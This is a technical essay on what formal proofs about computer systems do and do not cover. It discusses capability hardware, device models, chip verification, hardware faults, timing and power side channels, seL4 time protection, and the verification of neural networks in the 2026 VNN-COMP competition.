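On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number. CHERI replaces it with a *capability*, which combines the address with the range of memory it can be used to access and the operations allowed there. Each capability also has a one-bit tag that marks it as genuine. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and the result no longer works as a capability. Programs can narrow a capability's range but can't widen it.

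The theorem is roughly that no program, however malicious, can obtain a capability beyond those it could reach at the start. The guarantee lasts until control passes to another security domain, for example when the program calls the operating system. The proof relies on every capability that an instruction writes to a register being derived from the instruction's inputs by permitted operations, and on every memory access requiring a capability with the right range and permissions. If each instruction preserves the limit, so does every run, just as each pass through the loop preserved the invariant of the five-line program.

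Arm's definition of Morello has 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Two people completed the main proof in about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. They kept up with weekly changes to the design and found three mistakes that would have broken the guarantee. Arm fixed them before manufacturing the chip.

The team was careful to say that it had not proved "Morello is secure". Several things are outside the theorem, for different reasons:

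| Outside the theorem | Why |
|---|---|
| Whether the chip implements the instruction set | The proof would have been too hard |
| Timing and power use | The architecture deliberately leaves them open |
| Effects of several cores running at once | The model would have to include weak memory |
| The interrupt controller | The instruction set doesn't define it |
| Software that changes the mapping of virtual addresses | It needs its own proof |
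| External debuggers and privileged instructions that create capabilities | They can bypass the protection, so they must be off |
| The translation from ASL to Isabelle | ASL has no independent formal definition to compare it with |

The proof also relied on an automated solver for one lemma, and Isabelle didn't check the solver's answer. An ideal prover could easily prove that lemma and would help a great deal in verifying the chip and the system software. But it couldn't prove a limit on timing from an architecture that specifies none, because a chip could take any amount of time and still conform to the architecture.

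### Devices

Network cards, disk controllers and other devices are usually harder to model than the processor. Many can write to memory on their own (*direct memory access*, or DMA). They also raise interrupts, which can make the processor switch to other code between almost any two instructions. Reading from a device, unlike reading ordinary memory, can also change its state. For example, reading a character from a serial port removes it, so the next read returns the character after it.

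Proofs about machine code normally list what the code may change. a16z crypto's *Reading a machine theorem* explains an example where the list includes the instruction pointer, a register and some flags, and everything else must stay unchanged. This approach works well for arithmetic routines but can fail when the memory belongs partly to a device.

Suppose a network card writes incoming packets to an area of memory called buf. The first byte of each packet gives its length, and the program copies that many bytes to dest, which has room for 100:

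```
if buf[0] <= 100:
    copy buf[0] bytes from buf to dest
```

The program provably never writes past the end of dest in a model where memory changes only through the program's own stores. It reads buf[0] once for the test and once for the copy, and stores nothing in between, so both reads return the same number.

On the real computer, the card may write a new packet between the two reads. The program reads 60, which passes the test, then reads 200 and writes 100 bytes past the end of dest. The theorem is still true of its model, but it doesn't apply to this computer.

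The program can avoid the overflow by reading the length once:

```
n = buf[0]
if n <= 100:
    copy n bytes from buf to dest
```

If n is in a register, the card can't change it, so the proof now works even in a model where buf can change at any moment. In C, the programmer also has to mark the read as *volatile*. Otherwise the compiler may assume that memory doesn't change by itself and read buf[0] twice. But the copied bytes could still be a mixture of two packets. To rule that out, the proof has to assume that the card doesn't write to buf until the program has finished with it, and only the card's manufacturer can say whether that is true.

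The published assumptions of the seL4 proofs deal with the same problem. They require that devices with direct memory access be absent or well behaved, because a device could otherwise overwrite the kernel. System builders can often enforce this with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, but they then rely on the IOMMU and on the software that configures it. The original proofs also assumed that:

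- the processor works as its manual describes;
- the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code are right;
- the code that starts the kernel leaves it in a correct initial state;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations properly.

Given a detailed enough model, an ideal prover could help remove every assumption on this list except the one about the processor. seL4's designers reduced the device problem by running drivers outside the kernel as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver can't corrupt the kernel if its device lacks direct memory access.

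Accurate models of devices are difficult to get. Many devices run their own *firmware*, software that the manufacturer keeps secret and can replace with an update. The public description is often a prose manual. *Sockeye* (2025) presents a language for writing down what such manuals say about the security of a system-on-chip, which puts processors, memory controllers and devices on one piece of silicon. Its developers applied it to the manuals of eight systems and found many important ambiguities. Sometimes the documented hardware can't be configured to enforce a security property. The tool then identifies the behaviour responsible, so engineers can test on a real chip whether the hardware or the manual is wrong.

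Proofs can cover a whole small computer if there are good models of its devices. The xv6 verification includes interrupts, direct memory access and several processor cores. Its main theorem is that if someone types `echo hello world` and nothing crashes, the system can only output "hello world". The work took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. But xv6 normally runs on a few simple virtual devices with published interfaces. A laptop has far more devices, and the manufacturers of many of them publish much less.

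### From the instruction set to the chip

Engineers describe a chip's design in a hardware language that specifies exactly how its stored bits change on each clock cycle. Whether the design implements the instruction set is therefore a mathematical question, like whether a program meets its specification.

It is a hard question, because processors don't actually finish one instruction before starting the next. Consider these two:

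```
r1 = r2 + r3
r4 = r1 + r1
```

When one instruction writes a sum to register r1 and the next reads r1, a processor may start the second instruction before it has stored the sum. The design has to pass the sum directly to the second instruction or make that instruction wait. A proof must show that no sequence of instructions, interrupts and delays can make the outcome differ from running the instructions in order. Modern processors may have hundreds of instructions in progress at once, so the proof's invariant has to describe a huge number of possible situations.

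Many x86 processors add another layer by carrying out complicated instructions with *microcode*, short built-in programs made of simpler operations. *Microcode Verification* describes proofs about the microcode of an industrial x86-64 processor, based on the same specifications as the team's circuit proofs. Engineers were still changing the design during the proofs. Memory access and scheduling the simpler operations were harder to cover than arithmetic.

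Chip makers verify important parts of their designs, particularly arithmetic units, but still sell processors with defects. Luu, in *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, counts at least two serious defects in a single quarter. While previously working for a company that made Intel-compatible processors, Luu had come across several Intel bugs without looking for them. Manufacturers publish lists of known defects, called *errata*, and can correct some with a microcode update. In 2014 Intel disabled a whole group of instructions in some Haswell processors because of a defect. After that, a model that included those instructions no longer matched chips that people had already bought.

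An ideal prover would probably help more here than anywhere else in the stack, because the design is already a precise description and the instruction-set model supplies most of the specification. Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that the AI company Harmonic is using its prover, Aristotle, on hardware as well as software. But a prover needs the design, and Intel, AMD and Arm don't publish theirs, so their customers would have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what it had proved.

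The same applies to graphics processors. Fonseca also reports that the company SF-Tensor is formalising NVIDIA's PTX language in Lean to verify GPU programs. But NVIDIA's closed-source compiler translates PTX into the machine code that the chip runs, and NVIDIA documents that code only sparsely, so a proof about PTX has to assume that the translation is correct.

### Physical faults

A chip can have a perfect design and still give wrong results because of damage, wear or a manufacturing flaw. Engineers call this *silent data corruption* when the chip reports no error. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Some of these got only particular instructions wrong, or failed only at certain temperatures or with certain data.

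If one machine in 1,000 has a faulty core, a company with 10,000 machines should expect about ten faulty ones. A proof that the company's database never corrupts a record doesn't apply to those machines, and the company may not know which they are.

Memory has faults too. In a study of Google's servers published in 2009, more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error in a year, though the hardware corrected most of these errors. Repeated access to some memory cells can also change the data in neighbouring cells, an effect called row-hammer. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel produced such errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. Newer memory has countermeasures, but researchers have repeatedly found cases where these fail.

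A proof can account for hardware faults only by making assumptions about them. If a theorem shows that the output is correct whenever no fault occurs, and its other assumptions hold, then the probability of a wrong output is at most the probability of a fault. Engineers have to estimate the probability of a fault by measuring real chips.

A better hardware design allows a proof to depend on a weaker premise. Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 extra bits with every 64, enough to correct any single flipped bit in the group of 72. One can prove that a program reads back what it wrote as long as no more than one bit per group has flipped since the last correction. Suppose each bit has a chance p of flipping between corrections, independently of the others. The chance that at least one bit in a group flips is about 72p, but the chance that two or more flip is about 2,556p², because there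 are 2,556 pairs of bits. For p = 10⁻¹², error correction reduces the risk per group from about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

That calculation assumes that bits flip independently. Row-hammer can flip several bits in the same group because one pattern of access disturbs them all, so the real risk may be far higher than 3 × 10⁻²¹. An ideal prover could work out how many flipped bits a program can tolerate, but finding out how often bits flip together requires experiments on memory chips.

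## Leaks through timing and other side channels

A *side channel* is a physical or timing effect through which a system reveals information that its outputs do not contain. A correct program on a faultless chip can have one, because a proof of correct output covers only the output. Here are two ways to test whether the 32-byte strings a and b are equal:

```
for i from 0 to 31:
    if a[i] != b[i]: return false
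return true
```

```
d = 0
for i from 0 to 31:
    d = d | (a[i] ^ b[i])
return d == 0
```

In the second function, a[i] ^ b[i] is 0 only if the two bytes are equal, and d keeps every 1 bit seen so far. Both functions return true exactly when the strings are equal, and an AI prover could easily prove them equivalent. But the first function stops at the first mismatch, so its running time depends on where that mismatch is. If a is secret, the running time reveals information about it.

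The amount leaked can be bounded. If every pass through the loop takes the same time, the first function has at most 33 running times, one for each position of the first mismatch and one for a full match. One run therefore reveals at most log₂(33), or about 5, bits of a 256-bit secret. The average for a randomly chosen secret and a fixed b is far lower, about 0.04 bits, because the first bytes differ 255 times out of 256.

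The limit on total leakage grows with the number of runs. At 5.04 bits per run, 51 runs could in principle reveal all 256 bits of the secret, so a limit per run is useful only with a limit on how often the program uses the same secret. Designers can lower the limit per run by delaying replies. A service that replies only after 10, 20, 30 or 40 milliseconds has four possible response times, so the timing of each reply reveals at most 2 bits.

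### Comparing pairs of runs

The usual specification for secrecy is *noninterference*. A program satisfies it if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the observer. The comparison functions need a slightly weaker version because their answer depends on the secret. If the observer is allowed to learn the answer, the specification compares only runs that give the same answer. The first function still fails because it may return false after 1 byte with one secret and after 20 with another.

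A single run can't violate noninterference, because it doesn't show what would have happened with a different secret. Proofs therefore often use an invariant that relates two copies of the program. For the second function, the invariant is that both copies are always at the same line with the same value of i. If each instruction takes a fixed time, they also finish together.

The definition of noninterference depends on what the observer can see. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) distinguishes attackers who measure only a program's total time, attackers who share hardware with it, and attackers who follow its progress continuously. Suppose a program runs a 3-millisecond task and then a 5-millisecond task if a secret bit is 0, and reverses the order if the bit is 1. The total is always 8 milliseconds, so the program satisfies noninterference for the first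 kind of attacker but not for the last. An ideal prover could settle either claim, but somebody has to decide which attackers the proof should cover.

Refinement also does not always preserve confidentiality. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) gives the example of a random-number generator whose specification allows it to return any integer. An implementation that returns a secret number refines this specification, even though it leaks the secret. The seL4 team avoided the problem by removing from the kernel's specification every nondeterministic choice that a user program could observe. This took about 23 person-months, compared with 26 for the information-flow proof itself.

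### Constant-time code

Whether a program's timing depends on a secret is partly a matter of the processor. Reineke gives several examples:

| What the program does | When its time may depend on the secret |
|---|---|
| Multiplies by a secret | The processor has a shortcut for some numbers, such as 0 |
| Branches on a secret | The processor starts on the wrong branch first, or the branches occupy different parts of the instruction cache |
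| Reads memory at a secret address | The processor has a data cache, or the memory responds faster after some accesses than others |

A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from it takes a few cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds.

Cryptographic programmers deal with all three cases by following the rules of *constant-time* code:

1. Never branch on a secret.
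2. Never use a secret to choose a memory address.
3. Never give a secret to an instruction whose time depends on its operands.

The name is a little misleading, since the running time may still depend on public data, such as the length of a message. To choose between a and b according to a secret bit without branching, a program can compute

```
mask = 0 - secret
x = b ^ (mask & (a ^ b))
```

If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and x = b. If it is 1, the mask is all ones and x = b ^ a ^ b, which is a.

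The rules are precise enough for tools to check. A tool called ct-verif combines two copies of a program, as described above, and uses an automated solver to check whether they can ever branch differently or use different addresses. Other tools track which values could depend on a secret. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) wrote a checker of this kind for RISC-V binaries and proved it sound in about two days. It labels every register and byte of memory as secret or as public with a known value, and rejects the program if a secret reaches a branch, an address or a variable-time instruction. It approved a binary of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, in under a second. Such a checker may reject safe programs, because it treats anything computed from a secret as secret, even s ^ s, which is always 0.

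All of these results depend on the accuracy of the third rule's list of variable-time instructions, and an error in that list is another model gap. According to Lau and colleagues, the verified library HACL* assumes that integer multiplication takes constant time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors.

### What compilers do to constant-time code

A correct compiler can undo the programmer's protection against timing leaks. In the second comparison function, a bit of d that becomes 1 never goes back to 0. A compiler could use this fact to make the loop exit as soon as d isn't 0, which would make the second function very like the first. This change would satisfy the usual compiler correctness theorem, because the function would still return the same answers.

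Böhme cites work by D'Silva and colleagues on several standard compiler optimisations that provably preserve a program's meaning but can weaken its security. One of them deletes writes to memory whose values are never read. If a program overwrites a key with zeros before it finishes, the compiler may delete that write and leave the key in memory.

Bhargavan describes the same problem at Cryspen. The company's programmers follow careful coding practices to stop compilers from adding branches, but they don't prove that the compiled libcrux library resists side channels. He asks users to contact the company before using libcrux if such attacks are a crucial concern for them.

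There are two good remedies. One is to prove a stronger theorem about the compiler, that whenever two runs of the source program take the same branches and access the same addresses, the corresponding runs of the compiled program do too. Barthe and colleagues proved this for a modified version of CompCert. The other remedy is to check the binary, as Lau and colleagues did. Finding the proofs is probably the main difficulty in both, so AI provers should help a great deal.

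### Hardware-software contracts

Constant-time rules rest on assumptions about processors, and the disclosure of *Spectre* in January 2018 showed that one of them was wrong. When a processor reaches a branch, it often guesses which way the program will go and continues from there, which is called *speculative execution*. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the discarded work may remain in the caches and can affect the timing of later instructions. A program can therefore leak data through instructions that, according to its source code and the instruction set, it never executed.

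Instruction-set definitions usually don't specify timing, so they neither forbid timing leaks nor warn programmers about them. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding a *contract* that lists what each instruction may reveal. Programmers must keep secrets out of everything on the list, and chip designers must ensure that nothing else leaks.

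Reineke illustrates this with a simple processor on which division takes 32 cycles, or 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Here are three possible contracts:

| A division may reveal | Does the processor comply? |
|---|---|
| The number being divided | No |
| The divisor | Yes |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes |

The processor breaks the first contract because dividing a number by 0 takes a different amount of time than dividing it by 42. It satisfies the other two, but the third is more useful to programmers because it lets them divide by a secret that is always at least 2.

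A contract splits one hard proof into two. The software proof shows that any two runs of a program that differ only in their secrets reveal the same things under the contract. The hardware proof shows that the observer cannot distinguish two runs that reveal the same things under the contract and start with identical caches and other hidden state. Together, the proofs establish noninterference on the chip, and neither needs the details of the other. To cover speculation, a contract can also list what instructions reveal when the processor executes them after a wrong guess.

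The second proof requires the chip's design, so most of this work is on open-source RISC-V processors:

| Tool or project | Processors | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| LeaVe | DarkRISCV, Sodor-2, Ibex | Timing follows a given contract |
| Contract Shadow Logic | Sodor-2, a simple out-of-order processor | Timing follows a given contract |
| VeloCT | BOOM, a more complex out-of-order processor | Certain instructions are safe to use on secrets |
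| Granite | A four-stage processor built for the project | Timing follows a contract and results are correct |

An *out-of-order* processor starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, which makes it faster but much harder to verify. VeloCT can handle BOOM, an out-of-order processor, partly because it proves a less useful result. Its list of safe instructions excludes branches and memory accesses even on public data, and few programs can avoid using them.

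LeaVe and the method in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) assume that the processor computes the right results, and both require someone to supply the contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) reduces that work by deriving the contract from the chip design and a template of possible leaks. People still have to choose a template that can describe the actual leaks well.

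Lau and colleagues' proof, which Rocq checks, relies on an imaginary second processor. This *shadow* processor has the same control logic as the real one but works with dummy data and receives only what the contract reveals. For example, the real multiplier is faster when either input is 0, so the contract reveals whether either one is 0. If so, the shadow multiplies zeros, and otherwise it multiplies nonzero numbers. The proof shows that the two processors stay in step on every clock cycle. The shadow never has the secrets, so the timing the two processors share can't depend on those secrets.

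The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. One register holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. A program that writes a secret to this register can reveal the secret later through the jump, even if the program never branches on a secret. The original contract did not list such writes, and neither did earlier work that proved software constant-time for RISC-V. Lau and colleagues couldn't complete the proof until they added these writes to the contract.

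The final theorem covers the Salsa20 binary running on the processor. It no longer depends on the contract, since a mistake in it would have broken one of the two proofs. It still depends on a model of memory in which response times may vary with addresses but not with the stored data, and on an unverified 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language. The processor runs one thread, and the team has not yet tested it as part of a complete chip. Published effort figures cover only parts of the project, such as adding branch prediction, which took less than a day.

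### Commercial processors

Arm, Intel and RISC-V International have each added a guarantee to their instruction sets that the execution time of certain listed instructions doesn't depend on the data they process. Software has to turn on a mode to get this guarantee on Arm and Intel processors, while RISC-V processors that support the feature always provide it.

These promises help with the third constant-time rule, but they are not a full contract. An instruction's execution time may still depend on other things, such as the addresses it uses, and the promises do not rule out leaks through speculation. As of October 2026, Reineke says that stating the promises precisely as contracts is an open research question.

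Proving that a commercial processor satisfies such a contract is further off. Reineke thinks current methods probably can't handle processors that complex, even if the manufacturers, who have the designs, use them. An ideal prover could remove that obstacle for manufacturers, but it might also show that a processor doesn't satisfy the contract. The manufacturer would then have to accept a weaker contract or change the design.

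Researchers can test a chip without access to its design. A tool such as Revizor generates small programs and pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under a contract, runs them on the chip and checks for observable differences between the runs, any of which would violate the contract. Researchers have used this approach to find several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

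### seL4 and Spectre

The seL4 kernel already had a machine-checked proof of confidentiality when Spectre appeared. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had written in *seL4*, their account of the proof, that it covered *storage channels*, such as memory and registers, but not timing. Böhme's claim that Spectre violates the property the team had verified is misleading, because the theorem remained true of its model, which had no clock.

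Murray and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and listed timing channels that certainly existed in seL4, including shared caches. They also described how a program could delay the switch to the next partition by making a system call just before its time ran out. They thought nobody could fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary hardware, and that the best hope was to reduce how much information they carried. Heiser (2018) labelled seL4's proofs "spatial isolation only" in *Stop the Leaks!*, a talk given six months after Spectre.

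Spectre still gave anyone relying on seL4 to keep secrets more reason to want a proof that covered timing. Heiser (2019), in *Security Needs a New Hardware-Software Contract*, wrote that timing channels had been a "known unknown" for several decades, while speculation was an "unknown unknown" until recently. Many people had thought of timing channels mainly as a way for a malicious program to send secrets to an accomplice, or as a problem for careless cryptographic code. Spectre showed that speculation could make an innocent program leak secrets through them.

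### Time protection

Operating systems use memory protection to stop one program from reading another's memory. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed an equivalent protection against timing leaks and described an implementation in an experimental version of seL4. Two security domains should share hardware whose state affects speed only if the system resets that state in between.

The larger caches are big enough to divide, so the system gives each domain memory that uses a different part of the cache, and one domain's activity can't displace another's data. The system can't divide the smaller caches and branch predictors inside the processor core this way, so it has to clear them whenever it switches domains. Clearing a cache takes longer if it holds more modified data, and that delay would reveal something about the previous domain's activity, so the system waits until a fixed time before starting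 the next domain.

This requires hardware support. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors in the original study had no instruction for clearing many of these components, and sometimes no way to switch them off. Software therefore could not close some channels. Researchers later gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that clears everything in the core and waits for a set time. The instruction increased the chip's area by 0.4% and took no longer than clearing the main data cache.

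Buckley and colleagues found a way to prove that time protection works without a detailed model of the caches, which manufacturers don't publish. Their model records only the set of addresses that a domain might touch, not the order in which it touches them, and their proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within that set. The proof requires only that the set stay inside the domain's own part of memory, so the set can include many addresses that the domain never uses.

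They prove that if the kernel keeps to these sets and the hardware meets certain requirements, no information passes between domains through the timing of shared hardware. The theorem covers one processor core without hardware multithreading, and domains that don't communicate at all.

The proof for seL4 itself is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reports that the team abandoned its first approach, which recorded the touched addresses in the kernel's specification. This broke many existing proofs that relied on certain operations changing nothing, and over 685 breakages remained after some repairs. The team is now proving an invariant instead, that the kernel's references never point outside the permitted set, and must then extend the result to the C code. AI provers are already good at this kind of proof repair, so the delay is probably weak evidence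 about what will be possible in a few years, though the hardware requirements will remain.

Communication between domains makes the problem harder. Suppose the policy allows information to flow from S to T but not back, and S writes messages to memory that both can access. T's reads change the contents of the cache, and S may later detect this as a difference in speed. Copying each message into separate memory for T closes this channel but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page. The team is now working with a RISC-V cache that can clear one section at a time, which would let domains share memory with less overhead.

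### Power, heat and radio

A computer's power use, heat, radio emissions and sound can also depend on the data it is processing. Buckley and colleagues exclude these side channels because exploiting them generally requires being near the machine. Lau and colleagues exclude power use and differences in timing within a clock cycle. These exclusions are sensible for a server in a locked room, but not for a bank card that an attacker can take home.

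Some proofs do cover leaks through power consumption. *Masking* replaces a secret bit s with two bits, r and r ^ s, where r is a fresh random bit. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so measuring either one alone reveals nothing about s. The program computes with both and combines them only at the end. One can prove that, until then, an observer who learns only one value at a time learns nothing about s.

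Hardware can break that last assumption. If a processor writes r ^ s to a register that held r, the register changes exactly when s is 1, and changing a bit takes power. A proof therefore has to account for which values interact inside the processor. Bloem and colleagues wrote contracts that describe these interactions and verified the small Ibex processor against them. They had to map the processor's state to the contract's by hand. The result depends on their model of how bit changes affect power use, which only measurement can confirm.

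No complete list of such channels exists. A noninterference theorem covers only the observations its model includes, so it doesn't rule out leaks through any other physical quantity that varies with the data. Böhme notes that papers on new side channels often introduce a new logic to describe them, because existing logics can't express the leak. An ideal prover could check a design against every channel on a list, but finding a channel that isn't on the list takes experiments on real machines. Until a channel is found, the practical defences are those that work without knowing it, such as keeping strangers away from the machine, replacing keys often and storing fewer secrets on it.

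## Components learned from data

A neural network is a program that does arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called *weights*. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large collection of examples. The finished network is as definite as any other program, but no programmer chose its weights for reasons that a proof could spell out. People also train networks mainly for tasks they can't define precisely enough to program, such as recognising a pedestrian.

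### Robustness

A network that labels photographs is *locally robust* at an image x if it gives every input within distance e of x the same label as x. The distance is usually the largest change in any single pixel value. With e = 1/255, every pixel value may go up or down by at most one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

If robustness only requires that a network's label stay the same when the pixels change within a limit e, a network can be robust and wrong. A network that labels every image "dog" is robust at every image, for every e. More realistically, a network may mistake a photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign and keep making that mistake however the pixels change within the limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a definition that excludes these cases by requiring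 the correct label throughout, but a person then has to supply the correct label for each image.

No useful network is robust everywhere. One can turn any image into any other of the same size in at most 255 steps, each changing pixel values by at most 1/255. If a network were robust at every image with e = 1/255, its label would stay the same at each step, so it would give every image the same label. A robustness theorem therefore has to specify which images it covers.

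Researchers often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved the network robust. The table gives figures for three networks from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification tools. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs.

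| Images and radius | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The researchers trained these networks to make robustness provable, which greatly reduces their accuracy. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

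### "Detects every pedestrian"

To specify that a car's detector finds every pedestrian, someone has to define which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody has written such a definition. A program that applied it would be a perfect detector, and people train networks because they don't know how to write that program. Some arrays, such as one that shows a distant blur, may have no right answer.

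The specification could instead describe the street: whenever a person is within 50 metres of the car, the resulting camera image leads to a detection. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide proofs of this kind into three parts:

1. An *environment proof* shows that the car is safe if the detector meets some requirement about people and distances.
2. An *embedding proof* shows that the detector meets this requirement if the network has some property stated in terms of its numerical inputs.
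3. A *network proof* shows that the network has that property.

The second part is missing for pedestrians. It requires a mathematical description of how people look to a camera in any clothes, posture, weather and light.

The competition's vision problems avoid this difficulty because they require proof of a narrower property. One set uses a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property is that after any small change to a given image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

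Another set, MetaRoom, covers small movements of a camera in a room. The best tools proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

A third set replaces the camera with a second trained network, which generates a picture of a car at a requested distance. The property to prove is that the first network's estimate of the distance is close to the one requested. This gives the input a physical meaning, but the theorem covers only pictures that the second network can generate, which excludes cars in fog if it never generates them.

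### How the tools work

Most verified networks consist of layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise.

If the on-off pattern of all the units is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and standard methods can quickly decide whether any input with that pattern breaks the property. An exact search can check the patterns one at a time. Many units are always on or always off for the inputs in question, but if 100 can be either, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

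*Interval bounds* avoid the search by working out a lowest and highest possible value for each unit, layer by layer. This is fast, but it ignores connections between units. Suppose two units both receive x, and the network subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1.

Each unit's value is in [0, 1], so the interval for y is [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], but y is always 0. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls errors like this "stupid mistakes", though it says such methods work well in practice.

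The errors can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for part of the calculation in networks that recognize handwritten digits. The resulting output bounds differed from those of a tighter method by less than 10⁻⁷ in a two-layer network, by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

The tighter method, *linear relaxation*, bounds each unit by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers. In the example, x is never negative, so both units equal x and y = x − x = 0 exactly. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, each unit may output either x or 0. ReLU(x) then lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and at least −1/2. Intervals would again give [−1, 1].

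*Branch-and-bound* removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0, both units are on and y = x − x = 0. If x < 0, both are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0. Two cases are enough here, and in larger networks good bounds often settle a huge number of patterns at once, but in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

### The 2026 competition

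The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It decided 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It had also won in each of the previous five years, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

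Vibecheck came second with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. AI can therefore write a verifier that is nearly the best in the world, but most of the methods Vibecheck uses were already known.

The winner's results varied widely between kinds of network:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
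| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules for advice to pilots | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | Robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, photographs | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
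| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear functions approximate these products badly.

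The overall rate of 94% is weak evidence of how many useful properties are provable, because people select which problems to include. For example, the team that supplied the transformer problems had removed cases that were easy to prove and cases with known counterexamples.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The set contains so few counterexamples that a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten incorrect results, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Entrants don't have to supply proofs that an independent checker could verify, although the organisers hope to require them eventually. Trusting these results therefore means trusting the whole tool, including its floating-point arithmetic, which has led to false guarantees before. An AI prover could help by turning a tool's search into a proof that Lean or Rocq can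 check.

### Aircraft

ACAS Xu shows how much easier the problem is when a network's inputs have physical meaning. Its 45 networks advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 300 units and five inputs, which include the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One rule is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. An aviation expert can judge whether this rule is right, and a programmer can translate it into limits on the five inputs.

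Early tools took from seconds to days on these problems and never finished some of them. In 2026 three tools decided all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In the 47 cases where a network broke a rule, the counterexample was a specific encounter between two aircraft, which an expert can examine.

As with McCarthy's program for landing aircraft, proofs about the advice don't show that the aircraft will be safe. Some competition problems also include motion. In one set, a network helps keep a simulated machine safe, and the invariant to prove is that every state the network marks as safe leads to another safe state. The winner proved six of the 12 problems in this set and refuted the other six. In another set, about a small drone, the model of the drone's motion is a trained network, so what a proof shows about a real drone depends on how well that network imitates it.

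### Language models

A language model converts each token in its input, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Researchers can define robustness for embeddings as they do for pixels, but distance between embeddings is a poor measure of meaning. For example, "Take the tablets" and "Don't take the tablets" differ by one word but require different answers.

The safeNLP problems involve two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and one that deals with medical questions. The researchers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, and used a separate language model to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing those lists and asked whether every point in the box gets the right label. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, at least one point gets the wrong label. But a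 mislabelled point may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the researchers didn't generate may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

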